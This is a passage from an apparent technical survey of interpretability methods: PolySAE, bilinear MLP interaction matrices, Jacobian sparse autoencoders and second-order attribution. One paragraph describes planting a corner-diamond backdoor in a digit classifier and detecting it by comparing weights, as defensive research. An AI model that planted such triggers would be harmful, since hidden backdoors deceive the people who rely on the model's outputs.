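Koromilas, Demou and colleagues took a different route, without specifying any roles. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the ordinary SAE encoder and let the decoder multiply latents:

x̂ = b + Σ_i z_i a_i + λ_2 Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j b_ij + λ_3 Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k z_i z_j z_k g_ijk

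Here a_i is latent i's usual direction, b_ij is a direction for a pair, g_ijk is a direction for a triple, and λ_2 and λ_3 are learned constants. If both constants are zero, this is an ordinary SAE. Without the cubic term, the interaction of two different latents (each going from 0 to 1) is 2λ_2 b_ij, so the decoder can represent interactions that a sum cannot.

With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million unordered pairs, and a separate 768-number direction for each would take some 100 billion parameters. PolySAE instead gives each latent a short row of numbers u_i and composes every pair direction from the same few output vectors c_r:

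b_ij = u_i1 u_j1 c_1 + u_i2 u_j2 c_2 + … + u_i64 u_j64 c_64

If only two output vectors were in use, and the rows were (0.5, 0.2) for "star" and (0.4, −0.1) for "coffee", the pair direction would be 0.2 c_1 − 0.02 c_2. The first-order directions a_i use the same rows, extended to 768 entries. For GPT-2 Small, the product terms make the SAE only about 3% larger. Sharing rows could also help with rare pairs, since a pair that never occurs in the training sample still gets a direction from rows learned on its two latents' other activations, though that direction may be meaningless.

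The researchers trained PolySAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, using three ways of enforcing sparsity and 64 active latents per token. PolySAEs reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs, with higher squared error in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. Since an ordinary SAE is a special case of a PolySAE, one would expect lower errors if products explained much that sums miss. The product terms may instead have changed what the individual latents represent.

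The probing results fit that explanation. Koromilas and colleagues measured how well the single latent that best separated two classes of text could classify them. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 points on average, with gains of 11 to 12 points for GPT-2 Small but only 1 to 5 for Gemma, the largest of the four models. The tasks included recognising a text's language, its news topic or the occupation of the person in a biography. These results suggest that the latents match familiar categories better, but none of the tasks depends on who did what to whom.

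Other recent designs use products differently. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes KronSAE, whose latents form grids. Each latent is an approximate AND of two elements, one from each of two short lists, so two lists of 100 elements could define 10,000 latents. The latents of *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) are sums of products of the entries of the activation vector x, and together they reconstruct the table of these products, xx^T, instead of x. PolySAE instead multiplies sparse latents, which are easier to label than vector entries.

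### What a learned pair term represents

A pair term could stand for a frequent combination, a compound concept or a binding. Koromilas and colleagues tested the first possibility on a million web texts. The size of PolySAE's pair terms had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. The high correlation is expected, because covariance is itself computed from joint activity. The low correlation rules out the possibility that PolySAE's pair terms simply record frequency, but it doesn't support either of the other two explanations, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

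The examples in the paper mostly look like compounds. The pair "star" and "coffee" has a strong term and is active on "Starbucks", "business" and "man" on "businessman", and "Canada" and "oil" on the Keystone pipeline. To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with non-negligible weights, and 12% scored above 0.9. The model saw the tokens that most activate each latent and sentences in which both were active, and judged how well the sentences matched the combined concept. A pair that is active together only because of a shared topic could also score well, so the 12% would be more informative alongside the same rating for pairs with negligible weights.

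A steering experiment on GPT-2 Small supports PolySAE's individual latents, but supports its pair terms only indirectly. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name Keystone XL, and PolySAE's directions raised the intended word's rank more than an ordinary SAE's did for 21 of 27 concepts. The researchers added only the two first-order directions, a_i + a_j, and left out the pair term b_ij.

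PolySAE's pair terms cannot by themselves represent binding, because z_i z_j = z_j z_i, so the decoder cannot treat (dog, cat) differently from (cat, dog). The outer product xy^T can, because x and y are separate vectors, whereas PolySAE multiplies z by itself. If "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" activate the same latents equally, all their products are equal too. The cubic terms have the same limitation. The paper calls one of them, for "proved", "stars" and "reputation", a "three-way relational binding" in which all three must be present, but that condition is a logical AND, which does not specify the role each one plays.

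A PolySAE might still have role-specific latents, such as "dog as agent", which would record the binding without the products. The products also wouldn't solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of two events in one sentence. If one person is loved and the other hated, "Mary as patient" is multiplied with both "loves" and "hates", whether Mary is the one loved or the one hated.

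## Pairwise weights in bilinear layers

PolySAE multiplies latents in a dictionary that researchers train alongside the network. In a bilinear layer, the network itself does the multiplying, and its weights determine how strongly any two features interact. The layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function. For an input vector x, it computes

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and then multiplies h by an output matrix P. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret than ordinary MLPs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, a team that included Sharkey, worked out how to find features and small circuits in the weights.

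### The interaction matrix

Each entry of h belongs to one neuron and is the product of two inner products, one with a row w of W and one with the matching row v of V:

(w^T x)(v^T x) = x^T (w v^T) x = Σ_i Σ_j w_i v_j x_i x_j

Row i, column j of the matrix wv^T is the weight on the product x_i x_j. Usually a researcher cares about some direction u in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the logit of a particular word. If neuron a adds c_a along u for each unit of its activation, then

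output along u = x^T B x, where B = Σ_a c_a w_a v_a^T

B is the interaction matrix for u. The interaction matrices for all the output entries form a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons, the tensor has 134 million entries, but it is computed from W, V and P, which together have only 3.1 million.

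B contains more than the layer uses. Take a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), whose output is x_1 x_2. Its interaction matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Exchanging w and v gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the output is x_2 x_1, which is the same number. In general, any square matrix splits into two parts:

B = ½(B + B^T) + ½(B − B^T)

The first part is symmetric. The second, A, is antisymmetric, meaning that A^T = −A. Since x^T A x is a single number, it equals its own transpose, x^T A^T x, which is −x^T A x. It must therefore be zero for every x, so replacing B with its symmetric part leaves x^T B x unchanged. In the example, the symmetric part has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0).

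In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) show that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts are equal. So a large weight for "dog" in W and for "cat" in V would not indicate that the layer treats them as an ordered pair, because a layer with W and V swapped would behave identically.

The symmetric matrix B gives interactions in the sense defined earlier. Let x = r + ap + bq, where p and q are feature directions, a and b are their strengths, and r is the rest of the vector. The only term of x^T B x that contains both a and b is 2ab p^T B q, so switching both features on from 0 to 1 gives an interaction of 2p^T B q. This number does not depend on r or on the starting values of a and b, whereas the interaction for ReLU(a + b − 1) depended on the range of the inputs. A table of weights can therefore fully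 describe a bilinear layer but not an ordinary MLP. In most transformers, normalisation before the layer rescales x by an amount that depends on the input, so the table describes the layer's response to the rescaled vector.

### Eigenvectors

A table with 512 rows and columns is still hard to read. Because B is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors e_i of length one, and

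x^T B x = λ_1 (e_1^T x)² + λ_2 (e_2^T x)² + …

Each term now involves only one eigenvector, so a researcher can examine each eigenvector separately. The neuron above has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5.

| Input x | (e_1^T x)² | (e_2^T x)² | 0.5 × first − 0.5 × second | x_1 x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
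| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

On inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron is an AND. One eigenvector is the sum of x_1 and x_2 and the other is their difference, so neither corresponds to a single input. When only one input is on, it activates both eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel. An AND between two features therefore appears as a pair of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs, and looking at only the positive one would suggest that either feature is enough to activate the neuron.

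Keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to B for that number of eigenvectors. B's eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but a network's features need not be. Pearce and colleagues give this as a reason to expect the eigenvectors to be hard to interpret when many of them matter.

### Using a dictionary, or doing without one

If SAEs have already supplied features for the layer's input and output, the interaction matrix can be rewritten in terms of them. Substituting x = Σ_i z_i d_i, where d_i is the decoder direction of input latent i and z_i its activation, gives

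x^T B x = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j (d_i^T B d_j)

Pearce and colleagues set u to the encoder direction of an output latent, because the encoder determines when that latent is active. A ReLU then turns the sum into the latent's activation. The equation is exact for the SAE's reconstruction of x, but it omits any part of x that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. With 2,048 input latents, each output latent has about 2.1 million pair weights, including those that pair an input latent with itself. If 30 input latents are active, only 465 of those weights affect the result.

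Without any features, one can flatten the tensor into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, then apply a singular value decomposition. This is a simple form of higher-order SVD. It returns output directions in order of importance, each with its own interaction matrix, which has eigenvectors as before. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues found these directions no easier to interpret than the digits themselves.

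### What the eigenvectors of image classifiers show

The digit classifiers have a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output, so each digit gives a natural direction u. After training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, only a few of each interaction matrix's 512 eigenvalues were large. Drawn as images, the first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 pick out its top stroke at different heights, and the next two pick out its lower part. Negative eigenvectors tend to pick out strokes that would make the image a different digit. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the top eigenvectors detect edges in specific places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

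Separately trained models of the same size had similar top eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9. The models needed few eigenvectors to classify the digits. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), kept 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. The later paper reports a loss of 0.01% from keeping only a handful. MNIST is an easy task with output directions known in advance, so these results establish little about larger networks.

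Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a task from a public interpretability challenge. The challenge's classifier labelled an image "true" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark exchanged, and "false" otherwise. Other researchers had already worked out this rule for the original network, using the training data and a hint. The method does not apply to that network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large, and its eigenvector looked like the target picture. The square in (e^T x)² explains the second half of the rule, since a strong match and a strong mismatch both give a large value. This network needed biases, constants added to Wx and Vx, to learn a threshold. A bias can be treated as an extra input that always equals 1, so it gets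 its own row and column in B.

### A circuit for "not"

For language, the team trained a transformer with six bilinear MLPs and about 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs and described one circuit, which they say they cherry-picked. In this circuit, two output latents are active on words like "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the other does this for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The two latents' decoder directions are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

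In the first latent, the strongest pair weights connect features for negation words to features that promote negative words. Either kind of feature has almost no effect alone. If a passage makes "sad" a likely next word and the current word is "not", the circuit promotes "nice" instead. The interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, the same pattern as the AND neuron. When the latent was active, its activation had a correlation of 0.66 with an estimate from the two corresponding eigenvectors alone, and 0.76 for large activations.

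This is an interaction as defined earlier, and it can be read directly from the weights. It isn't binding, because the strongest pairs involve only sentiment and negation and don't identify which character in the story is not sad.

The researchers also checked how many output latents such approximations fit, using this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most latents had a correlation above 0.75. They calculated the correlations only over inputs where the latent was active, so they did not penalize approximations that wrongly predicted activity on other inputs. How simple a bilinear layer looks also depends partly on the SAE. As the team trained SAEs on one layer for up to 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell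 only from 0.17 to 0.15.

### What a bilinear layer costs

Most competitive language models use SwiGLU, a gated MLP with a smooth nonlinear function. The exact method only works on models trained with bilinear layers, so it matters how much these layers reduce performance. Pearce and colleagues compared the loss (lower is better) of six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters using three gated layers, including ReGLU, whose nonlinear function is a ReLU.

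| Layer | Loss after the same number of epochs | Loss after the same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs, but each of its training steps took longer. The team cites a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers did better than ungated ReLU MLPs.

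They also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to bilinear layers. SwiGLU's nonlinear function, x times sigmoid(βx), becomes linear when β is 0, so they gradually lowered β during training. After 400 million tokens, the model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data with β unchanged.

Later evidence on how well bilinear layers perform is mixed. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each and measured how much data they needed to reach the same loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers came out about equal. Also replacing softmax attention with a polynomial version raised the data requirement by about 4%, though he estimates the change in efficiency at between 15% worse and 10% better. In his smaller models, the polynomial versions did much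 worse. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse and are less data-efficient than SwiGLU in some settings. It proposes another activation function that closes the gap while keeping the useful structure in the weights.

Another option is to approximate the model without changing it. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives quadratic approximations to ordinary MLPs, whose coefficients have the same kind of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors describe the approximation exactly, but they describe the MLP only as well as the approximation fits it. *CP-MLPs* (2026) instead writes bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU layers in one tensor notation, which shows what each type adds to the plain product.

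### Deeper networks and other successors

The output of a second bilinear layer is quadratic in the first layer's output, so it contains products of up to four inputs. In principle, one can decompose the last layer, treat each of its eigenvectors as an output direction for the layer before, and repeat this back to the input. With 300 eigenvectors per step, two layers give 90,000 input eigenvectors for each output direction, and three give 27 million. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expected this method to be useful only for small networks.

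Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* by decomposing all the layers together and keeping only the directions at each layer that affect the final output. In a three-layer network that classifies photographs of house numbers, they removed about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. They estimated that the data passing between layers had 83 to 229 effective dimensions when they analysed each layer separately, but only 2 to 13 when they used the joint decomposition. Across networks with one to four layers, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower than with ReLU layers.

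In the first two layers, about 90% of the interaction matrices' norm was in the row and column for the constant input. A feature multiplied by a constant is a linear term, so these layers mostly added features up. The interactions between features were largely in the last layer.

Riggs's polynomial attention replaces the softmax with the entry-by-entry product of two separate tables of attention scores. Combined with bilinear MLPs, it makes nearly the whole transformer a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the weights of such models to measure how similar two networks are, and they applied this measure to a two-layer attention model throughout its training. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) finds only three substantive works that apply tensors to interpretability, including bilinear MLPs and TensorLens. TensorLens writes an entire transformer as a single tensor,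 but unlike a bilinear layer's tensor, it changes with the input.

Bilinear autoencoders apply the same algebra to activations instead of a network's weights. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports that, on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, reconstruction error was lower when each latent could combine several directions than when it had only one. The individual latents weren't stable, agreeing 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity, although the overall subspaces agreed above 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. The paper doesn't test the effect of removing latents, which it leaves to future work. The latents also lose order, because they reconstruct the table xx^T, whose entries for x_i x_j and x_j x_i are always equal.

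### Why (dog, cat) and (cat, dog) share an entry

A bilinear layer's pair weights don't depend on the order of the two features. The layer multiplies two linear projections of the same vector, so the weight between "dog" and "cat" is d_dog^T B d_cat, which equals d_cat^T B d_dog for any symmetric B. The layer can still treat "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" differently if the network represents each animal differently depending on its role, because the two sentences then produce different vectors.

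Suppose, as in Wattenberg and Viégas's matrix binding, that x = R_1 s + R_2 t, where s is the agent's word vector, t is the patient's, and R_1 and R_2 are fixed matrices for the two roles. Then

x^T B x = s^T (R_1^T B R_1) s + t^T (R_2^T B R_2) t + 2 s^T (R_1^T B R_2) t

The first two terms each depend on one animal. The last term pairs agents with patients through the matrix M = R_1^T B R_2, which need not be symmetric even though B is. In the earlier example, "the dog chased the cat" gave (1, 0, 0, 1) and "the cat chased the dog" gave (0, 1, 1, 0). A neuron with w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and v = (0, 0, 0, 1) computes x_1 x_4, which is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. The entry of M is 0.5 for a dog agent and a cat patient, and 0 for a cat agent and a dog patient.

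With role-specific latents, a researcher would see the interaction as a weight between "dog as agent" and "cat as patient". With latents for "dog" and "cat" that ignore roles, they would see the same number whichever animal is the agent. The weights show how the layer uses an ordering that some earlier computation must have put into the vector. They don't establish whether that ordering reflects roles or only which animal the sentence mentions first.

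The earlier paper by Pearce and colleagues gives an example of word order entering through the input. In a one-layer language model, the MLP's input contains the current word's vector and, through attention, earlier words' vectors, each multiplied by the output-value matrix of the head that moved it. The team tabulated how strongly pairs of an earlier word and the current word predict a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights joined an earlier verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", to a current comma or colon. Swapping the two words gives a different entry, because the head's matrix then applies to the comma instead of the verb. The weights distinguish an earlier word from the current one, which is useful for punctuation but doesn't separate agents from patients.

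### Pairs that never occur together

The weights give a value for every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together in the sample, for which co-occurrence scores provide no information.

Digit classifiers trained without added noise overfitted, and their top eigenvectors had large values at pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely extend. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a faint pattern without having to run the network. The pattern was confined to pixels that are active in less than 1% of images, and adding it made the classifier mislabel other digits as the one they had chosen.

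Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in a corner and the label 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The researchers then compared copies of the network saved before and after the backdoor was introduced. They scored each similarity measure by how much more similar copies were within the two groups than between them. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.24 for the symmetrised weights, and 0.43 for the part of those weights that feeds the digit 9. It was 0.62 for outputs on images with the diamond, but that test requires knowing the trigger. Comparing weights required an earlier, clean copy of the network, and it pointed to the affected digit but did not identify the diamond.

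The tables cover every pair, including pairs that don't matter. In the one-layer language model, they sometimes gave high weights to strange pairs of words, which Pearce and colleagues attributed to noise or to the limited rank of the matrices. Only 2,048 neurons set the 2.1 million pair weights for each output latent, so many weights must be side effects of others. And if the input latents come from an SAE, the table has no row for a feature that the SAE's training data never contained. To tell which large weights the network relies on, a researcher still has to check which latents are active together on real text.

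## Sparse dependence of output features on input features

The weights of a bilinear layer give the exact strength of the interaction between every pair of inputs, but few trained language models have such layers. Farnik and colleagues work with ordinary MLPs and seek a weaker result. They train one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents. Training the two SAEs separately does not encourage this. An output latent with a clear label might still depend a little on every active input latent, which the researchers compare to a Python function with 32,000 arguments that would be nearly impossible to reason about. Their Jacobian SAEs make the MLP's input, its output, and the connections between them sparse, whereas a transcoder leaves the input and output dense.

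### The Jacobian penalty

The method trains two top-k SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y. Let s_j be the activations of the input SAE's latents and t_i those of the output SAE's. To get from s to t, the input SAE's decoder rebuilds x, the MLP processes the result, and the output SAE's encoder converts the MLP's output into latents. The Jacobian of this chain has a row for each output latent and a column for each input latent:

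J_ij = ∂t_i / ∂s_j

If J_ij is 0.3, a small increase in input latent j raises output latent i by 0.3 times as much. The training loss is

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

where MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error. If λ is zero, this trains two ordinary SAEs. The MLP's weights stay fixed throughout, so training can reduce the penalty only by choosing different latents.

With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for one token and a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k latents are active on each side, so with k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token can differ from zero. The rows of inactive output latents are zero because a small change in the input does not bring those latents into the top k. Farnik and colleagues make the columns of inactive input latents zero as well by adding a second top-k step before the decoder,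 which leaves the activations unchanged but blocks the derivative for any latent that is off. They do this because switching on another latent would make more than k active, which the SAE cannot produce. The zeros in these columns are therefore not evidence that the MLP would ignore the inactive latents.

For an MLP like GPT-2's, with input matrix W_1, output matrix W_2 and nonlinear function φ, the remaining block is a product of matrices:

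J = (E W_2) D (W_1 U)

U contains the decoder directions of the active input latents, E contains the encoder directions of the active output latents, and D is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes, φ′. Entry (i, j) of J is a sum over neurons, where each term is the product of input latent j's effect on the neuron, the neuron's current slope, and the neuron's effect on output latent i. For a given pair of latents, only the slopes change from token to token.

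Computing the formula takes three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the experiments, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about a tenth to the training time.

### Results on the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues ran their experiments on three open language models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. For small λ, the SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. When λ rose above 1, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE, and the researchers leave the reason to future work. They judged the best compromise to be a λ of about 0.5 for the largest model and 1 for the smallest.

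The latents remained about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. In the interpretability test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it most, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts would activate the latent.

Measuring sparsity was harder because the Jacobian entries of active latents are never exactly zero. The researchers counted entries above a small threshold, such as 0.01, but a penalty that made every entry smaller would also lower this count. They therefore computed several norms of the Jacobian, some of which depend on all the entries and others mostly on the largest few. If every entry had shrunk by the same factor, all the norms would have too. The Jacobian did shrink slightly, but most of the change came from many entries becoming small while the largest ones stayed large.

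As a control, the team also trained SAEs on the same language models with their weights randomly re-initialised. Earlier work by three of the researchers and a colleague had found that ordinary SAEs get roughly equal interpretability scores on random and trained networks, so those scores can't be used to show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. By contrast, Jacobians were sparser in trained networks than in random ones, and the penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained networks.

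A reader objected in the comments on the post announcing the paper, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, that if training had only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant, fewer entries would exceed the threshold but the computation would be just as dense. Stretching the activations along one output feature's direction would also enlarge that feature's entries without changing what the MLP computes. One of the paper's authors agreed that the team should report more data on the random networks, and said the comparison was not a central claim. The check with several norms addresses the effect of the penalty, so it doesn't settle whether the difference between trained and random networks is partly a difference in scale.

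### Large changes to one latent

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, so an output latent could have a derivative of zero with respect to an input latent and still change a great deal if that input were switched off. To see how often this happens, Farnik and colleagues varied one input latent at a time, holding the others fixed, and recorded the output latent as a function of that input. Of 10,000 such functions, 88% were straight lines, 10% were zero up to a threshold and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% had neither shape. Jacobian SAEs had a higher share of straight lines than ordinary SAEs.

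They also lowered input latents by 1, a large change given that the median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs of input and output latents, the size of the Jacobian entry almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent. However, this percentage weights every pair equally, and Jacobian SAEs are trained to make most entries close to zero, so many of the successes must be pairs where the derivative correctly predicted almost no change.

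Most of the failures were pairs with an entry near zero but a large change. In these cases, the input latent was typically just above a threshold, and lowering it took the output latent to zero. These cases make up roughly 2% of pairs, or about 20 of the 1,024 entries for each token. A list of dependencies that keeps only the large entries would omit them.

### Hard-to-interpret pairs

It is also unclear how to interpret a pair of latents that the Jacobian connects. Farnik and colleagues collected texts for the 32 pairs with the largest average entries in Pythia-410M and published five of them. In one pair, both latents are active on tokens like "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". In another, both respond to "non-", and in a third, to text about food service. The latents in the other two pairs are also closely related, with one pair responding to tokens in German names and the other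 to phrases with "there". The researchers call the pairs generally interpretable but describe interpreting them as "very subtle and complex".

Five pairs are a small sample, but they suggest that the strongest connections often link a feature to a near copy of itself on the other side of the MLP. Knowing that the MLP's response to "non-" depends mainly on a latent for "non-" is useful, but finding how a network combines different features would require examining weaker connections.

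### Gated MLPs, attention and several layers

The published method covers one MLP at a time, and its formula applies only to MLPs like GPT-2's. That leaves out models with gated MLPs, among which *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Farnik and colleagues expected the extension to be fairly easy. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since written out the Jacobian of the gated MLP in Google's Gemma models, although they used it to check how faithfully transcoders imitate the MLP, not to train SAEs:

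J = W_down [ diag(σ′(g) ⊙ W_u x) W_g + diag(σ(g)) W_u ], where g = W_g x

Here σ is the nonlinear function, and diag places a vector's entries on the diagonal of a matrix. The formula is no harder to compute than the one for GPT-2, but that doesn't establish that a gated MLP has a sparse Jacobian. A comment on the announcement post mentions evidence that transcoders work less well on gated MLPs.

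Normalisation and attention are harder to handle. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, calculated that the full Jacobian of GPT-2 Small's attention layer would take up 2.25 terabytes for a text of 1,024 tokens, because every position can affect every later one. The Jacobian of the usual normalisation step would take up 768 megabytes. They fine-tuned a model to replace that step with a simpler function that acts on each entry separately. They then extended the penalty to the MLP together with its normalisation and the residual stream that bypasses it, but they could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, which include attention.

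Their paper also reports an independent test on a tiny four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The researchers ranked the connections between input and output latents by importance, removed more and more of them, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A pair of SAEs scores well if a few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the originals. In total across the four MLPs, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary top-k SAEs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. They were also much worse in the first layer, where the researchers suspect they had tuned λ poorly, but the scores there were too small to affect the total much.

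The score rewards both sparse connections and good reconstruction, and improving one can worsen the other. When Fillingham and colleagues measured the effect of removing connections alone, the strongest penalty they tried improved the third layer's score by about 90%, but every penalty setting worsened the last layer's score. This suggests that not every MLP can be described with sparse connections, at least by this method and in a model this small.

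To cover several layers, Fillingham and colleagues propose Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary includes all the latents of earlier layers plus some new ones. This lets a feature that persists through the network keep the same latent. Across whole transformer blocks, these SAEs scored 63% better than ordinary SAEs relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% worse in absolute terms. Bigger dictionaries have many more possible connections, which inflates the relative score.

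Before Jacobian SAEs, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, rotated each layer's activations to align with the main directions of the Jacobian to the next layer. In a modular addition network and an image classifier, this found features that mattered more for the computation than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In GPT-2 Small and a smaller language model trained on TinyStories, the connections stayed relatively dense and the features were no easier to interpret. The method assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, whereas Jacobian SAEs have 32 or 64 times as many latents as dimensions.

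### Depending on two inputs is not combining them

A sparse Jacobian shows which input latents affect an output latent. Whether they affect it jointly is a separate question, and neither the penalty nor the tests on large changes answer it. Compare a sum and a product of two input latents:

| Output | Jacobian at (1, 1) | Jacobian at (1, 0) | Interaction from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 + s_2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
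| s_1 s_2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

At (1, 1), the two functions have identical Jacobians and incur the same penalty. The product would also pass the test for straight lines, even though its output is purely an interaction between the latents. If s_2 is held at 2.5, the output is 2.5 s_1, a line through zero, and lowering s_1 by 1 lowers the output by 2.5, as the derivative predicts. The same is true with the latents exchanged. The derivatives give a wrong prediction only when both latents change. Starting from (1, 1), they predict that removing both would lower the output by 2, but it falls by 1.

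Farnik and colleagues describe the MLP as mostly linear in terms of the latents, but their test shows only that it is mostly linear in each latent separately. A product of latents would also pass that test, although its Jacobian varies with the input, unlike that of a function linear in all the latents together. The paper's summary statistics suggest some variation of this kind. For Pythia-410M, the median pair of latents had an average entry size of 0.00068, and the median standard deviation of an entry across tokens was 0.00026. If most of these functions are straight lines, changing an input latent's own activation doesn't change the slope, so most of the variation must come from the rest of the input. This is only weak evidence of interactions, since half the pairs had at most six nonzero entries in the sample. Gated MLPs probably contain more interactions, since their neurons multiply.

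The penalty could even hide an interaction. At (1, 1), the penalty for the product is 2, one for each input latent. If the input SAE had a single latent for "both present" and the output copied it, the penalty would be 1. Training may therefore favour combined latents like "red circle", and the SAE's encoder would then do the combining that the researcher wanted to find in the MLP.

The Jacobian alone does not recover relations or binding either. Its entries have a direction, from input latent to output latent, but this reflects the order of computation, not roles such as who chased whom. As with a bilinear layer's pair weights, any information about roles has to come from the latents.

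Jacobian SAEs are still useful for finding interactions because they reduce the number of pairs to check. With 32 active input latents, 496 pairs might interact in their effect on a given output latent. If the output latent depends on only three of those input latents, there are only three pairs to check, for instance with a mixed second difference, the four-term formula used earlier to define an interaction.

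This shortcut is safe only if the list of dependencies comes from many inputs. In the product, the derivative with respect to s_1 is zero whenever s_2 is off, so a researcher who looked only at the point (1, 0) would drop s_1 from the list. A Jacobian SAE would also miss s_2 there, because s_2 is inactive and the extra top-k step sets its derivative to zero, although the true derivative is 1. Both dependencies show up only on inputs where the two latents are active together, so a Jacobian SAE, unlike the weights of a bilinear layer, gives no information about pairs that never co-occur in the sample.

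## Second-order attribution: measuring the joint effect of two features

A Jacobian SAE can narrow an output latent's inputs to a short list, but the researcher still has to find out which of them act jointly. Ordinary attribution methods divide a network's output among individual features. Second-order attribution also assigns a share to each pair, based on how much the effect of one feature changes when the other changes. Researchers developed most of these methods for a model's inputs, such as the words of a film review, and have only recently applied them to SAE latents and attention heads.

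### Derivatives and differences

The mixed derivative and the four-term finite difference, the interaction measures defined earlier, both equal 0 for a + b and 1 for ab. The finite difference here compares the input (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0).

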